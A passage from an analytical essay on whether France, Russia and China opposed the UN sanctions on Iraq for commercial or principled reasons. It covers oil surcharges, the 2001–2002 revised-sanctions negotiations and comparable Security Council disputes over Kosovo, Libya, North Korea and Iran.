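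A state company's payments give Russia a possible reason to avoid close scrutiny of the trade, though they do not show that the Russian foreign ministry approved them. Russia's interest would then be in protecting its companies from investigation, which is different from wanting the sanctions to end.

Iraq's leaders put income ahead of influence when they demanded cash, and this upset their system of political favours. Most established customers stopped buying when Iraq raised the surcharge. In the first half of 2001, four traders (Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol) financed more than 60 per cent of Iraq's exports, buying mainly through companies registered in Liechtenstein, Italy, Switzerland and Malaysia. France and China lost their usual places among the largest buyers.

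French companies were especially unwilling to pay the surcharges, according to *Regime Finance and Procurement*. Total and SOCAP stopped contracting directly with Iraq after the phase in which the surcharges began. But some companies used intermediaries to hide their purchases, and French prosecutors later accused Total of obtaining Iraqi oil this way.

In 2013 a Paris court acquitted Total, Pasqua and the other defendants in the main French case. An appeal court convicted Total in 2016 of bribing foreign officials and fined it €750,000, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2018. The officials were Iraqi and the bribes were the surcharges paid to Baghdad, so the conviction did not establish that Iraq had bought the French government's support.

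### Reward or cause

The three states that argued most strongly for lifting the sanctions also received the most oil. Iraq chose its customers based on what their governments were already saying, so this pattern would exist even if the oil had no effect on their policies. Comparing oil contracts with positions in the Security Council therefore cannot show which came first.

Debts and hopes of oil contracts already existed in 1994, but allocations came too late to start the opposition, and Iraq did not systematically award them on political grounds until 1998. Allocations might still have kept governments opposed to the sanctions when they would otherwise have lost interest or made a deal with Washington.

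At the beginning of the Programme, Ramadan and Rashid persuaded Saddam Hussein to sell oil to American companies in the hope of softening American policy. Ramadan told the committee that they saw no change and gave the oil to Russian companies instead. The attempt was short, and the United States was probably the government least likely to respond, because it had strong strategic reasons for keeping the sanctions. Its failure suggests that oil contracts could not overcome firm opposition to Iraq, but a government that was undecided or already sympathetic might have reacted differently.

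Australia is a similar case. The Australian wheat exporter AWB was one of the largest food suppliers under the Programme, and the committee found that Iraq had received kickbacks on AWB's contracts. Australia still sent troops for the invasion in 2003. Extensive trade with Iraq, even when corrupt, did not necessarily lead a government to oppose the United States.

France offers a better test because it lost its favoured position. French companies were among the three largest national groups of buyers in each of the Programme's first seven phases. They fell to fourth in the eighth phase and out of the top five in the ninth, then briefly returned in fifth place before leaving the top five for good. This decline came after they refused to pay surcharges, not after a change in French policy. If French policy had depended on access to oil, France should then have moved towards the American position.

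French policy softened on one point in 2001, when France was more willing than Russia to accept the British and American plan for revised sanctions. This fits the commercial explanation, since French companies had less trade left for Iraq to take away. But the plan also promised the freer civilian trade that France had wanted, so France had a reason to accept it regardless of its oil purchases. France and Russia both voted for all three of the main Iraq resolutions between November 2001 and November 2002. Russian companies had remained large buyers of Iraqi oil throughout, so it is hard to attribute the French votes to lost oil.

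France's later opposition to the war is clearer evidence against the view that oil allocations drove its policy. France led the opposition to an invasion in early 2003, more than two years after its companies' direct purchases had collapsed, so its policy cannot have depended on keeping its place in the Programme. The evidence is imperfect because French companies could still get oil through intermediaries. They also still hoped to develop the Nahr Umar and Majnoon fields, so the evidence does little to weaken a commercial explanation based on future oil fields.

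Iraq openly traded oil for the cooperation of neighbouring governments. It signed trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt that brought it about $8 billion outside UN control. Officials negotiated quantities and terms of payment, and a Turkish trade official and the Iraqi oil minister signed minutes of their talks. Iraq sold crude oil to Turkey and Syria for about $6 a barrel less than the UN price. Turkey planned to buy at a rate of almost 20 million barrels a year in 2000, so a full year at that discount would have saved it nearly $120 million. A Russian company would have needed hundreds of millions of barrels to make as much from the margins recorded under the Programme.

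The investigators published no agreement with France, Russia or China that exchanged oil for a vote. Governments would have had good reason not to write one down, and friendly states may not have needed to. A former presidential secretary did tell the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had arranged to pay a Russian intelligence officer $15 million to $20 million in instalments from September 2002. *Regime Strategic Intent* presents this as an attempt to give others a financial stake in the Iraqi government's survival. The claim rests on a detainee's account, and the payments it describes began eight years after Russia started to oppose the sanctions.

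Iraq's leaders thought using oil against the sanctions had been moderately successful, according to the same work. They may have measured success by how much trade escaped control rather than by Security Council votes. In January 2000, eight months before the surcharges began, Saddam Hussein said that the Council would not lift the embargo but that it would "corrode by itself". On that view, he needed neighbours to buy his oil and companies to pay him in cash more than he needed another resolution from France or Russia.

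## The 2001–2002 dispute over revised sanctions

In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed letting far more civilian goods into Iraq, and Iraq threatened to take business away from governments that supported the plan. The dispute is the best available test of whether France, Russia and China put civilians or contracts first, although other things also changed during it.

### The British and American plan

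When President George W. Bush met Tony Blair at Camp David in February 2001, he complained that Iraq's government was evading the sanctions while Iraqi children suffered from them. John Sawers, then Blair's foreign affairs adviser, recalled the conversation for Britain's public Iraq Inquiry (2016). Both leaders wanted narrower sanctions that would be easier to defend. By May British officials had a draft resolution, which the Iraq Inquiry summarises. It would have:

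- let Iraq import everything except arms and sensitive items through a fast procedure;
- put those items on a list and controlled them more tightly;
- brought Iraq's illegal oil sales into the Oil-for-Food Programme, with its neighbours' agreement;
- strengthened the monitoring of Iraq's land, sea and air borders.

The existing rules let exporters send Iraq only what the Council or the 661 Committee had permitted, while the draft would let them send anything not on the new Goods Review List. The American delegate told the Council that even listed items would be reviewed rather than automatically refused.

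In March Sawers had circulated a paper containing what he called "implicit deals", which the Iraq Inquiry sets out. France and Russia would get faster approval of contracts, and Iraq would have more freedom to buy civilian goods, if they accepted continued UN control of Iraq's oil money. Iraq's neighbours would get lawful civilian trade if they helped bring all of Iraq's oil revenue under that control.

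Iraq's leaders had little to gain from these deals. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British intelligence reported in July 2001 that all of Saddam Hussein's close associates had become dollar millionaires through sanctions-breaking trade. Tighter border controls would have threatened that income, and freer civilian imports would have weakened Iraq's best argument against the embargo. In early June Iraq stopped selling oil through the Programme in protest. The Australian newspaper Green Left reported that year that Vice President Ramadan had warned that adopting the plan would end the Programme altogether.

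### The debate of June 2001

On 1 June the Council extended the Programme by a month in Resolution 1352 and gave itself until early July to agree on new arrangements. About three weeks later Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, wrote to the American secretary of state, Colin Powell. He called the plan "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests in Iraq" and said Russia could not allow it to pass, according to press reports that the Jamestown Foundation summarised.

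Sergei Lavrov gave different reasons when the Council debated the plan in public on 26 June. He said it would keep sanctions in place without progress on disarmament. He argued that the review list went beyond the one already in use, and that part of it was so vague that members could block projects to rebuild Iraq's power, oil and other industries. He also objected that the draft had no provision for investment and assumed the UN could impose a new scheme without Baghdad's consent, which he called unrealistic and contrary to Iraq's sovereignty.

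Lavrov's complaint about the list had some basis. In May the British themselves had been urging Washington not to insist on an "unreasonably long list", a phrase the Iraq Inquiry quotes. In a press report, *Russians Oppose 'Smart Sanctions'*, Traynor (2001) thought commercial considerations were also partly behind the threat and mentioned a meeting that week of Russian oil and gas executives. He also reported that the Russian foreign ministry had linked the talks to American and British bombing in the no-fly zones.

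Russia offered its own draft, which would have suspended the sanctions indefinitely once arms inspectors returned (McMahon, RFE/RL, 2001). China's delegate called the draft useful. He said the sanctions had hurt large numbers of innocent women and children, and he wanted the Council to define clearly when they would end.

France was more favourable to the British draft. Its delegate said France had been asking for reform of the Programme for more than three years and supported moving decisions on contracts from the 661 Committee to UN staff. He argued that freer trade alone would not revive Iraq's economy, and asked the Council to allow foreign investment and cash spending in the oil industry. He also complained that smuggling worth several billion dollars meant the UN only appeared to control Iraq's money. Russia had shown little interest in the smuggling.

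On 29 June the United States announced that France and China had accepted the review list. By early July, according to the Jamestown Foundation, British and American diplomats had secured support for the plan from fourteen of the Council's fifteen members, all but Russia.

London and Washington considered forcing a vote to show how isolated Russia was. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, later explained that they decided not to split the Council so openly while a compromise was still possible. His written statement to the inquiry, *Developments at the UN*, describes this as quite a low point. Russia did not have to cast its veto.

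Wagner reports in *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime* that the Council unanimously extended the existing Programme for five months on 3 July, and that Iraq resumed its participation a week later. The old rules stayed in force, including the holds that Russia had been criticising.

### Releasing contracts to win votes

The United States had placed most of the holds, so it could offer other governments something they wanted by lifting them. It had already released more than $100 million of goods in March 2000 in the hope of strengthening support for the sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Under Pressure, U.S. Agrees to Lift Some Curbs on Iraq*. The releases of 2001 and 2002 followed the negotiations much more closely. Most of the details come from two *Washington Post* articles by Lynch that drew on UN records and diplomats, *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of U.S. Policy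 on Iraq* (2001) and *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (2002).

| Date | What Washington released or promised | State of the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2001 | $800 million, including over $200 million for firms in Russia, China, France and Tunisia | Russia had dropped its objection to Resolution 1352 hours earlier |
| 25–28 June 2001 | Over $80 million of Chinese contracts, nearly $60 million of it on 28 June | The United States announced China's agreement to the list on 29 June |
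| December 2001 to mid-January 2002 | Over $200 million of Russian contracts, including $147 million on 9 January | Russia and the United States were negotiating over the list |
| Late March 2002 | A promise to unblock over $700 million of Russian contracts | Russia agreed to the list in the same talks |

The sums are approximate, and the Russian figures may overlap, so they should not be added together. The release of 1 June helped civilians as well as exporters. Kofi Annan's office valued it at $703.5 million and listed contracts for farming, health, water and electricity, among others.

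The Chinese releases look more like a bargain. The largest contract, worth $28 million, was for mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, which the Pentagon had accused earlier that year of helping to upgrade Iraq's air defences. An American official denied any "quid pro quo" and told Lynch that Washington wanted to show Council members how differently the new system would work. China's deputy ambassador, Shen Guofang, said the United States had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". Unblocking contracts was one of those concerns, and China had also raised it on humanitarian grounds. But Iraqi civilians did not urgently need mobile phones, and it is hard to see why the Americans cleared these contracts that week unless they wanted China's agreement.

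Washington therefore released Chinese contracts before China accepted the list, and some Russian contracts before Russia did. It is less clear how much of the $700 million reached Russian companies before the May 2002 vote. PBS (2002) reported that on the day of the vote, diplomats still described the release of these contracts as a possible result of the resolution.

### What three British officials told the inquiry

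Sawers gave the Iraq Inquiry the most direct account of Russia's motives. He said senior Russians had told the British "authoritatively" that they were worried about their commercial position in Iraq. Iraq did not want the sanctions changed, and the British understood that it had threatened to cut off all of Russia's contracts if Moscow agreed. The Russians "were fairly open with us about that", he said. Greenstock gave a different reason. He thought the Russians would not help renew the sanctions without "clear measures, stepping stones" by which Iraq could get out of them.

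Sawers was speaking in December 2009, more than eight years later. He had advised Blair in London and had not negotiated in the Council, and he did not name the Russians who had spoken to him. But governments seldom invent a motive that makes them look mercenary, and Ivanov had given the same reason in a letter at the time, in June 2001. The letter is imperfect confirmation, because whoever passed it to the press may have chosen the sentence that most embarrassed Moscow.

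Greenstock knew the Russian diplomats in New York well and had argued with them for months, so he was well placed to report their case. He may have known less about what mattered to ministers in Moscow. At the time, he sounded more like Sawers. Wagner reported that Greenstock told the Council in the June 2001 debate that nobody should let "national economic self-interest" hold up measures that would help Iraqis. He may only have been trying to shame Russia into agreeing, or he may have come to take the Russian case more seriously later.

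The two accounts can both be true. Russia's largest claims on Iraq depended on an end to the sanctions, so a government thinking only about money would also have wanted a clear path to ending them. A Russian demand for "stepping stones" therefore fits both the commercial and the sovereignty explanations. Sawers' evidence is more useful for telling them apart, because an Iraqi threat to cancel contracts gives a government a commercial reason to refuse even if it has no opinion about open-ended sanctions.

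Carne Ross, who handled Iraq at the British mission in New York from 1997 to 2002, thought argument could still move the Russians. In *Testimony to the Chilcot Inquiry*, Ross (2010) recalled a meeting at which the British foreign secretary, whom officials had briefed in detail, took Ivanov through the plan and defeated his objections point by point. If Ross was right, some of the objections really concerned the plan's contents. But Ross later resigned over the war, and he argues throughout his statement that more diplomatic effort could have offered an alternative to it, so he had reason to stress what persuasion could achieve.

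Ross also thought Russia's refusal had damaged American trust in the Security Council. He told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia blocked the Americans even when they tried to ease the sanctions. This, he said, frustrated officials who wanted to work through the UN and gave "a lot of ammunition" to those who thought the UN was a joke.

Ross was judging opinion in Washington from New York, but Greenstock partly supports him, recalling that the frustrated Americans began to talk more belligerently about air strikes in the no-fly zones. The damage was limited, since the Bush administration kept negotiating with Russia and Bush brought Iraq back to the Council in September 2002. Some members of his government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein regardless of what Russia did about the list of goods.

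### Resolutions 1382 and 1409

Russia agreed to negotiate over the list in November 2001, when its relations with the United States had improved after the attacks of 11 September. On 29 November the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1382* (2001), which extended the Programme for 180 days and included the proposed list as an annex. The Council decided to adopt the list for use from 30 May 2002, subject to any refinements its members agreed on. It also mentioned "any clarification necessary" of Resolution 1284, whose conditions for suspending the sanctions Russia, France and China had found too vague.

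The talks that followed were largely about contracts. Russian sources complained that the Americans were ignoring Russia's traditional trading interests in Iraq and had let the value of frozen Russian contracts reach $860 million, according to AFP's *US Team In Russia For Talks On Iraqi Sanctions* (2002). Washington told Moscow that Russian contracts would move faster if it accepted the list. A diplomat on the Council told Lynch that the Americans would reward the Russians for accepting it, but that the Iraqis would probably punish them.

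The United States and Russia reached agreement in Moscow on 28 March. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost* reports that the United States agreed to unblock contracts worth over $700 million. Russia had also wanted to free more of the equipment needed to rebuild Iraq's infrastructure, but it was unclear how far it had succeeded.

On 14 May 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1409 by fifteen votes to none. China, France and Russia were among its sponsors (United Nations, *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq*, 2002). Weapons inspectors would examine contracts that included goods on a review list, and other civilian goods no longer needed the 661 Committee's approval. Iraq criticised the resolution but accepted the new arrangement two days later (Wagner, *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, 2002).

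By then the plan had lost its controls on smuggling, and people disagreed about who was to blame. Wagner and the Congressional Research Service (2002) both blamed Iraq's neighbours, who profited from the trade. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia would not agree to tighter borders, while Greenstock said Washington had chosen not to use political capital to press Syria, Turkey and Jordan (both in the Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, April to July 2002*). The neighbours were probably the main obstacle, since border controls could not work without them.

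Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary from June 2001, wrote in his 2012 memoir that the failure to get stronger measures effectively ended the policy of containing Iraq. Ross thought containment was still working. Straw had supported the invasion and Ross had opposed it, so each man's recollection of the sanctions suited his view of the war.

### Why Russia gave way

Russia refused the plan in 2001 and accepted a version of it in 2002, after Washington had released some Russian companies' contracts and promised to release more. Money would be the likely reason if nothing else important had changed, and on two points little had. Wagner describes the revisions to the list during the Russian and American talks as minor, so civilians probably gained little from the delay. Russia also had not obtained a clear way to end the sanctions, although on Greenstock's account the lack of one had made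 it refuse in 2001. The Iraq Inquiry records that in October 2002 Russia was still telling the Council that the "extremely ambiguous criteria" of Resolution 1284 let individual members keep the embargo indefinitely.

Other things had changed, however. The plan no longer included the controls on smuggling that had threatened the Iraqi leadership's income, so Moscow could expect less anger from Baghdad. An American attack on Iraq had also become much more likely. In *US and Russia*, Baker (2002) reports that Alexander Pikayev, a Russian military specialist, thought Moscow was making concessions on sanctions in the hope of delaying or diverting an attack. Another analyst in Moscow, Dmitri Trenin, thought Russia wanted any new government in Baghdad to honour Iraq's obligations to it. Pikayev's theory fits the opposition-to-force explanation, and Trenin's is a version of the commercial one.

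The contracts, the smuggling controls and the threat of war all pushed Russia to change its position, so the change is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than its original refusal. Its cooperation also had limits. When the Council adjusted the list in December 2002, Russia and Syria abstained while the other thirteen members voted in favour, according to UN News' *Security Council adjusts reviewable list of goods under Iraq oil-for-food programme* (2002).

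### Other reasons to refuse

A government that cared only about Iraqi civilians could have opposed the plan in June 2001. Iraq had just stopped selling oil through the Programme, and no relief scheme could deliver anything if Iraq refused to sell oil or order goods. The plan also lacked the investment France had asked for and kept the UN's financial control over the Iraqi economy, as MERIP's *smart sanctions* (2001) pointed out. The plan might also have prolonged the embargo by making it less embarrassing. Greenstock thought the Russians believed that humanitarian concern could bring down the whole sanctions system if they held out.

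Russia understood British intentions quite well, so its fear of an embargo without end was reasonable, whether it came from concern for civilians, respect for sovereignty or impatience to be paid. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sawers advised Blair in February 2001 to look for a policy Britain could sustain for as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, "if necessary the next six to eight years". A Foreign Office draft the following month called Iraqi compliance with Resolution 1284 "most unlikely".

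But other Council members shared many of these worries and still welcomed the plan. Mali objected to the UN's control of Iraq's oil money and to the lack of investment, much as Russia did. Ireland said Iraq would never prosper without foreign investment. Jamaica wanted time limits on all sanctions. None threatened to block the reform. They had far less trade with Iraq than Russia did and may have been less able to resist American pressure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

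Holding out also hurt Iraqis. The old system let the United States keep freezing contracts, and the value of its holds rose from about $3 billion in July 2001 to about $4.5 billion in May 2002, judging by figures from Lynch and CBS News. Adopting the plan earlier might not have helped much at first. By August 2002 the new procedures had freed only about $40 million of held goods, while contracts worth about $5 billion were still waiting, according to the United Nations. Even so, a government concerned about these delays had little reason to defend the system that caused them unless it expected the whole embargo to collapse soon.

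Russia probably objected to an open-ended embargo before Iraq threatened its contracts, since it had made that argument for years. The threat helps explain why Russia went further than France and China and was prepared to use its veto. Here the commercial pressure came before the decision, whereas Iraq gave many of its oil allocations to people who already supported it. Iraq also rewarded Russia afterwards. In the six months after the refusal, Russian companies signed more than $1.4 billion of contracts under the Programme and overtook Egyptian and French companies as Iraq's largest suppliers, according to UN diplomats who spoke to Lynch.

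### France and China

The episode shows less about France and China than about Russia because they did not have to defeat the plan themselves. Ivanov's veto threat reached Washington several days before the United States announced that France and China had accepted the review list. Each could please Washington by accepting the list while expecting Russia to stop the resolution. They had accepted only that part of the draft, and the Iraq Oil Forum's *Iraq-Russia* (2001) warned that their support might disappear before the next vote.

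France nevertheless took some risk by seeking agreement in the Council. It was one of Iraq's largest suppliers of civilian goods, although its companies had stopped buying much oil directly, and Baghdad denounced it scathingly. Besides humanitarian concern, France may also have had a security reason to support controls on military goods. According to Greenstock, the French government told Britain at the end of June 2001 that it believed Saddam Hussein was still developing chemical and biological weapons. France was less helpful on smuggling, despite its speech. Ross recalled having to fight both France and Russia in the 661 Committee to get breaches of the sanctions addressed.

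China praised Russia's rival draft but accepted the list within days, after Washington unblocked $80 million of its contracts. That sum was small beside the billions of dollars of Iraqi oil that Chinese companies bought under the Programme, and it could hardly have overcome a firm objection. Observers at the Arms Control Association believed that China did not oppose the reform in principle. More likely, the releases settled the matter for a government that was already close to agreeing. Iraq tried to reverse their effect. In July an official newspaper in Baghdad warned that Iraq might not honour the same contracts, according to AFP's *Iraq calls on China to reject 'smart' sanctions* (2001).

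## The three governments on the use of force and on other sanctioned states

Iraq's threat to cancel contracts helps explain why Russia refused the revised sanctions in 2001. But France, Russia and China had also objected for years to American air strikes on Iraq, and money is a less obvious reason for that. If they objected on principle to attacks without the Council's approval, or to outside control of a state's affairs, they should sometimes have held to that position even when it hurt their interests. They should also have taken the same position on countries where they had no debts or contracts to protect.

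### French patrols over Iraq

In 1991, after Iraq used helicopter gunships against a Kurdish uprising, the United States, Britain and France banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. The next year they added a southern zone, below the 32nd parallel, to protect Shia Muslims. The Security Council never authorised either zone, but few of its members protested, according to The Irish Times' *No sanction for zones*.

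Neither a strict view of sovereignty nor commercial interest alone easily explains France's part in the patrols. France sent armed aircraft over Iraq without the Council's approval, and it risked annoying Baghdad by continuing the flights while Total and Elf were hoping for Iraqi oil fields.

France left the patrols in stages. At the end of August 1996, Iraqi troops moved into the Kurdish area. In September the United States responded by firing missiles at southern Iraq and extending the southern no-fly zone to the 33rd parallel. According to MERIP, Russia and France denounced the American attack, Turkey refused the use of its airbases, and even Kuwait withheld its support. France kept patrolling the original zone but not the extension. According to the Independent's *France walks tightrope over Iraq*, this avoided an open split with the allies while keeping France publicly distant from the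 missile attacks.

That December France announced that it would also leave the northern patrols. Its foreign ministry said the mission no longer had the "humanitarian aspect originally envisaged", according to The Independent's *France quits watch over northern Iraq*. This was true, because the UN had taken over the relief work in the north. But it had done so in October 1995, more than a year earlier, so the stated reason does not explain the timing well. The mission's mandate was about to expire, which made December a convenient time to leave. The September attack and the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which Iraq's first oil cargo left in December, may also have contributed.

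France continued to patrol the south for two more years and stopped only after the American and British strikes of December 1998. Both times it pulled back after Washington escalated, as would be expected if it objected to the use of force. Iraq did not punish France for the patrols, which makes them weaker evidence against the commercial explanation. French companies were among Iraq's three largest groups of oil buyers throughout those two years.

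### Who could authorise an attack

France began objecting to American force at about the same time as it began objecting to the embargo. In October 1994, during the crisis over Iraqi troops near Kuwait, the French defence minister, François Léotard, publicly rejected the American justification for military action. Little of the soft balancing debate concerns these years, but resistance to American force was already one possible reason for France's break with Washington.

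In March 1998, when the Council endorsed Kofi Annan's agreement on access for inspectors, diplomats argued about "automaticity", meaning whether a member could attack as soon as Iraq broke the agreement or the Council would first have to decide what to do. MERIP, citing an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that every other Council member except Britain rejected the American claim that no further authorisation was needed.

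France, Russia and China had a selfish reason to insist on a second decision, because each could veto it. But the elected members, who had no veto, read the resolution the same way, so the three governments' legal position was reasonable whatever their motives.

The three governments did not always defend Iraq either. When Iraq froze its cooperation with UNSCOM in August 1998, all three voted the following month to condemn the decision. French and Russian officials said they were bewildered when Iraq ended cooperation altogether that autumn, because the Council had been moving towards their position.

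### The strikes of December 1998

In mid-December Richard Butler withdrew his inspectors without consulting the Council, and the bombing began while the Council was still discussing his report. The operation, which the Americans called Desert Fox, lasted 70 hours. According to Warwick, a reporter for Flight International, more than 300 American and British aircraft took part and hit almost 100 targets.

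Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and its parliament postponed a vote on START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals. China condemned the strikes and demanded that they stop. France reacted more mildly, regretting the attack but also blaming Iraq's leaders for it.

Russia risked slightly more with this reaction than with its usual abstentions, because it had defaulted on part of its debt that August and needed new loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States had great influence. But a recalled ambassador can return within weeks, and many members of the Russian parliament had opposed START II for years and may have welcomed an excuse to delay it.

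A purely commercial motive does not explain the anger well. Four days of bombing left Saddam Hussein in power, with his debts and contracts intact. A creditor had much more to fear from a war that replaced him. Russia may, however, have worried that such a war would follow. It had some reason to, because American officials had publicly linked the end of the sanctions to a change of government in Baghdad since 1997.

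The strikes made agreement over the sanctions much harder. American and British aircraft kept bombing targets in the no-fly zones almost daily, and MERIP argued that Desert Fox had largely ruled out any attempt to rebuild a consensus. Iraq had lost little. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in 2004, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Tariq Aziz had told him Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and preferred the second.

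### UNSCOM and American intelligence

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and depended on governments for information, equipment and many of its staff. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to listen to Iraqi military and security communications. American officials said the eavesdropping was meant to help the inspectors find hidden weapons. It could also have gathered intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security, because some of the Iraqi units that hid weapons also protected him.

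For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports showed that it was at least partly right. The reports gave other governments a strong reason, unrelated to trade, to distrust UNSCOM. A state that admits inspectors takes a much greater risk if their findings may also help another government to bomb it. Butler's defenders could reply that Iraq's concealment had left him little choice but to make surprise visits to sensitive sites, which required good intelligence.

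The reports cannot have started the campaign against Butler, since Russia, France and China had already called for his removal in December. The reports also justified only part of what the three governments wanted. Spying by inspectors was a reason to replace UNSCOM with a body whose staff worked for the UN, but all three still abstained on Resolution 1284, which created such a body.

### The refusal of 2003

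Of all these decisions, France's public opposition to the invasion was the most damaging to the government that made it. Jacques Chirac knew that the United States would invade regardless. An Iraqi promise of the Majnoon or Nahr Umar oil fields was worth very little, because the Iraqi government was about to fall. A French government that cared only about business in Iraq should have joined the winning side, or at least kept quiet.

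France had offered to stand aside quietly, but it led the opposition once Washington and London sought a second resolution. In December 2003 the United States barred French, German and Russian companies from the main contracts for rebuilding Iraq, worth $18.6 billion. France also risked its relations with the United States, which bought far more French goods than Iraq did. Chirac may not have foreseen all the consequences, and opposing the war was popular in France, but commercial interest in Iraq was a reason not to oppose it.

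Duelfer writes that Russia and France had assured Saddam Hussein that they would block any American proposal for the UN to take military action. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. In autumn 2002 France was talking to American commanders about contributing troops, so if it gave Saddam a firm promise that year, it was deceiving either Baghdad or Washington. Duelfer does not say who gave the assurances or when. Iraqi officials may have mistaken a vaguer statement for a promise, or believed a middleman who wanted to please them.

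Russia's refusal is less revealing, because Putin was unsure the war would remove Saddam Hussein and had Russian contracts to consider if it did not.

### The same governments in other disputes

This evidence does not fully separate principle from interest, because all three governments had money at stake in Iraq. Their votes on other countries help distinguish the two, since their interests there were different.

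| Dispute | What the Council voted on | Russia | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1992 | An air and arms embargo | For | Abstained | For |
| Libya, 1993 | A freeze on assets and a ban on some oil equipment | For | Abstained | For |
| Yugoslavia, March 1998 | An arms embargo | For | Abstained | For |
| Yugoslavia, March 1999 | A demand that NATO stop bombing | For | For | Against |
| Kosovo, June 1999 | UN administration of the province | For | Abstained | For |
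| North Korea, March 2024 | Renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions | Vetoed | Abstained | For |
| Iran, September 2025 | A six-month delay in the return of UN sanctions | For | For | Against |
| Iran, September 2026 | Renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions | Vetoed | Vetoed | For |

#### Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, three months after Desert Fox, and again without the Council's approval. Russia and China objected even though they had little trade with Yugoslavia, so commercial interest does not explain their opposition. Russia also took a financial risk. Its prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington to discuss IMF loans when he learned that the attack was imminent, and he ordered the aircraft back to Moscow. Russia got an IMF agreement later that year, but Primakov could not have counted on it.

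Russia had other reasons to care about Yugoslavia, including its long-standing ties to Serbia and the precedent that intervention there could set for Chechnya. Primakov's return is therefore evidence that Russia would risk money to oppose American use of force, but not that it acted on principle alone.

Russia's other votes on Yugoslavia show that its view of sovereignty was fairly flexible. It voted for an arms embargo in 1998. In June 1999 it voted for Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration for an initial twelve months and then until the Council decided otherwise. This gave each permanent member a reverse veto, the power to keep outside control of part of a sovereign state in place by blocking a decision to end it. Russia was complaining about much the same arrangement in the embargo on Iraq. The difference was that Russia had helped negotiate the terms for Kosovo and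 could block any change to them. Russia seems to have objected less to outside control itself than to Washington's ability to prolong it alone.

China was more consistent. It abstained on both the embargo and the UN administration, as the sovereignty explanation would predict, but vetoed neither.

France took part in the bombing, though it had no obvious commercial reason to. Its governments appear to have judged each war separately, and to have cared about the Security Council's authority mainly when they opposed the war.

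#### Libya

France was one of the states that demanded sanctions on Libya. The Security Council imposed them because Libya would not hand over suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie or cooperate fully with French investigators looking into the 1989 bombing of a French airliner over Niger. Libya could still sell oil under the sanctions, which made them much easier for European governments to support than the embargo on Iraq.

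Russia voted for the sanctions on Libya in 1992 and 1993, although Libya owed it several billion dollars from Soviet times. A government that always put debts first would have resisted them, as Russia later resisted the sanctions on Iraq. But Russia was much closer to Washington at the time of the Libyan votes than it was by the end of 1994, so debt is not the only difference between the two cases. China had little at stake in Libya and abstained in both votes.

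The Council suspended the sanctions on Libya in 1999, after Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects. When Britain proposed ending them in 2003, France threatened to block the vote until Libya agreed to pay more to the families of those killed on the French airliner. Libya had recently promised the Lockerbie families much more. France had complained for years that the United States could keep the sanctions on Iraq by itself, but it was willing to use the same power when French families stood to benefit.

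#### North Korea

The Council has sanctioned North Korea over its nuclear weapons since 2006, with Russia and China voting in favor. A panel of experts monitored how well states enforced the sanctions, and for fourteen years the Council renewed its mandate unanimously. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, which ended the panel. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

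The Russian delegate used arguments familiar from the Iraq debates. He said that the sanctions had no end date, heavily burdened the population and had not achieved their aims, and that the Council should review them. South Korea's delegate said that Russia had wanted a one-year limit on the whole sanctions regime. China's delegate agreed that sanctions should not be "set in stone or be indefinite".

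If Russia had acted on that principle, it should have refused to renew the panel years earlier, because the sanctions had been open-ended from the start. Russia's own dealings with North Korea, however, had changed. The American delegate pointed out that the panel had begun to report Russian violations during the previous year. The *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, cites an estimate that Russian ships had carried between eight and eleven million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023. A South Korean institute counted 21,000 North Korean troops sent to Russia by the end of 2025.

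China made the same argument as Russia about open-ended sanctions, but it did not rely on North Korean shells, and it only abstained. This suggests that the principle was enough to make a government criticize the sanctions, and that Russia cast its veto because it needed weapons. Russia's interest in North Korea was military rather than commercial, but like a state whose companies paid Iraq's surcharges, Russia had reason to avoid investigation.

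The sanctions themselves are still in force, because Russia cannot end them by veto, just as it could not end the embargo on Iraq. The panel was vulnerable because its mandate had an expiry date. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. United Nations (2025) includes the team's first report, which mainly covers arms transfers and other military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Some Council members feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council created.

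#### Iran

In the dispute over Iran, France, Germany and Britain triggered a mechanism to restore UN sanctions on 28 August 2025, accusing Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement. France, Britain and others had negotiated the mechanism in 2015 so that Russia and China could not veto the restoration. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay to allow more diplomacy. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. France voted against because Iran had not resumed cooperation with inspectors or shown where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

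Most Council members hold that the sanctions returned the next day. Russia and China deny that they returned, arguing that the three European states had no right to use the mechanism and that the Council's role in the matter ended on 18 October 2025, when the 2015 resolution was due to expire.

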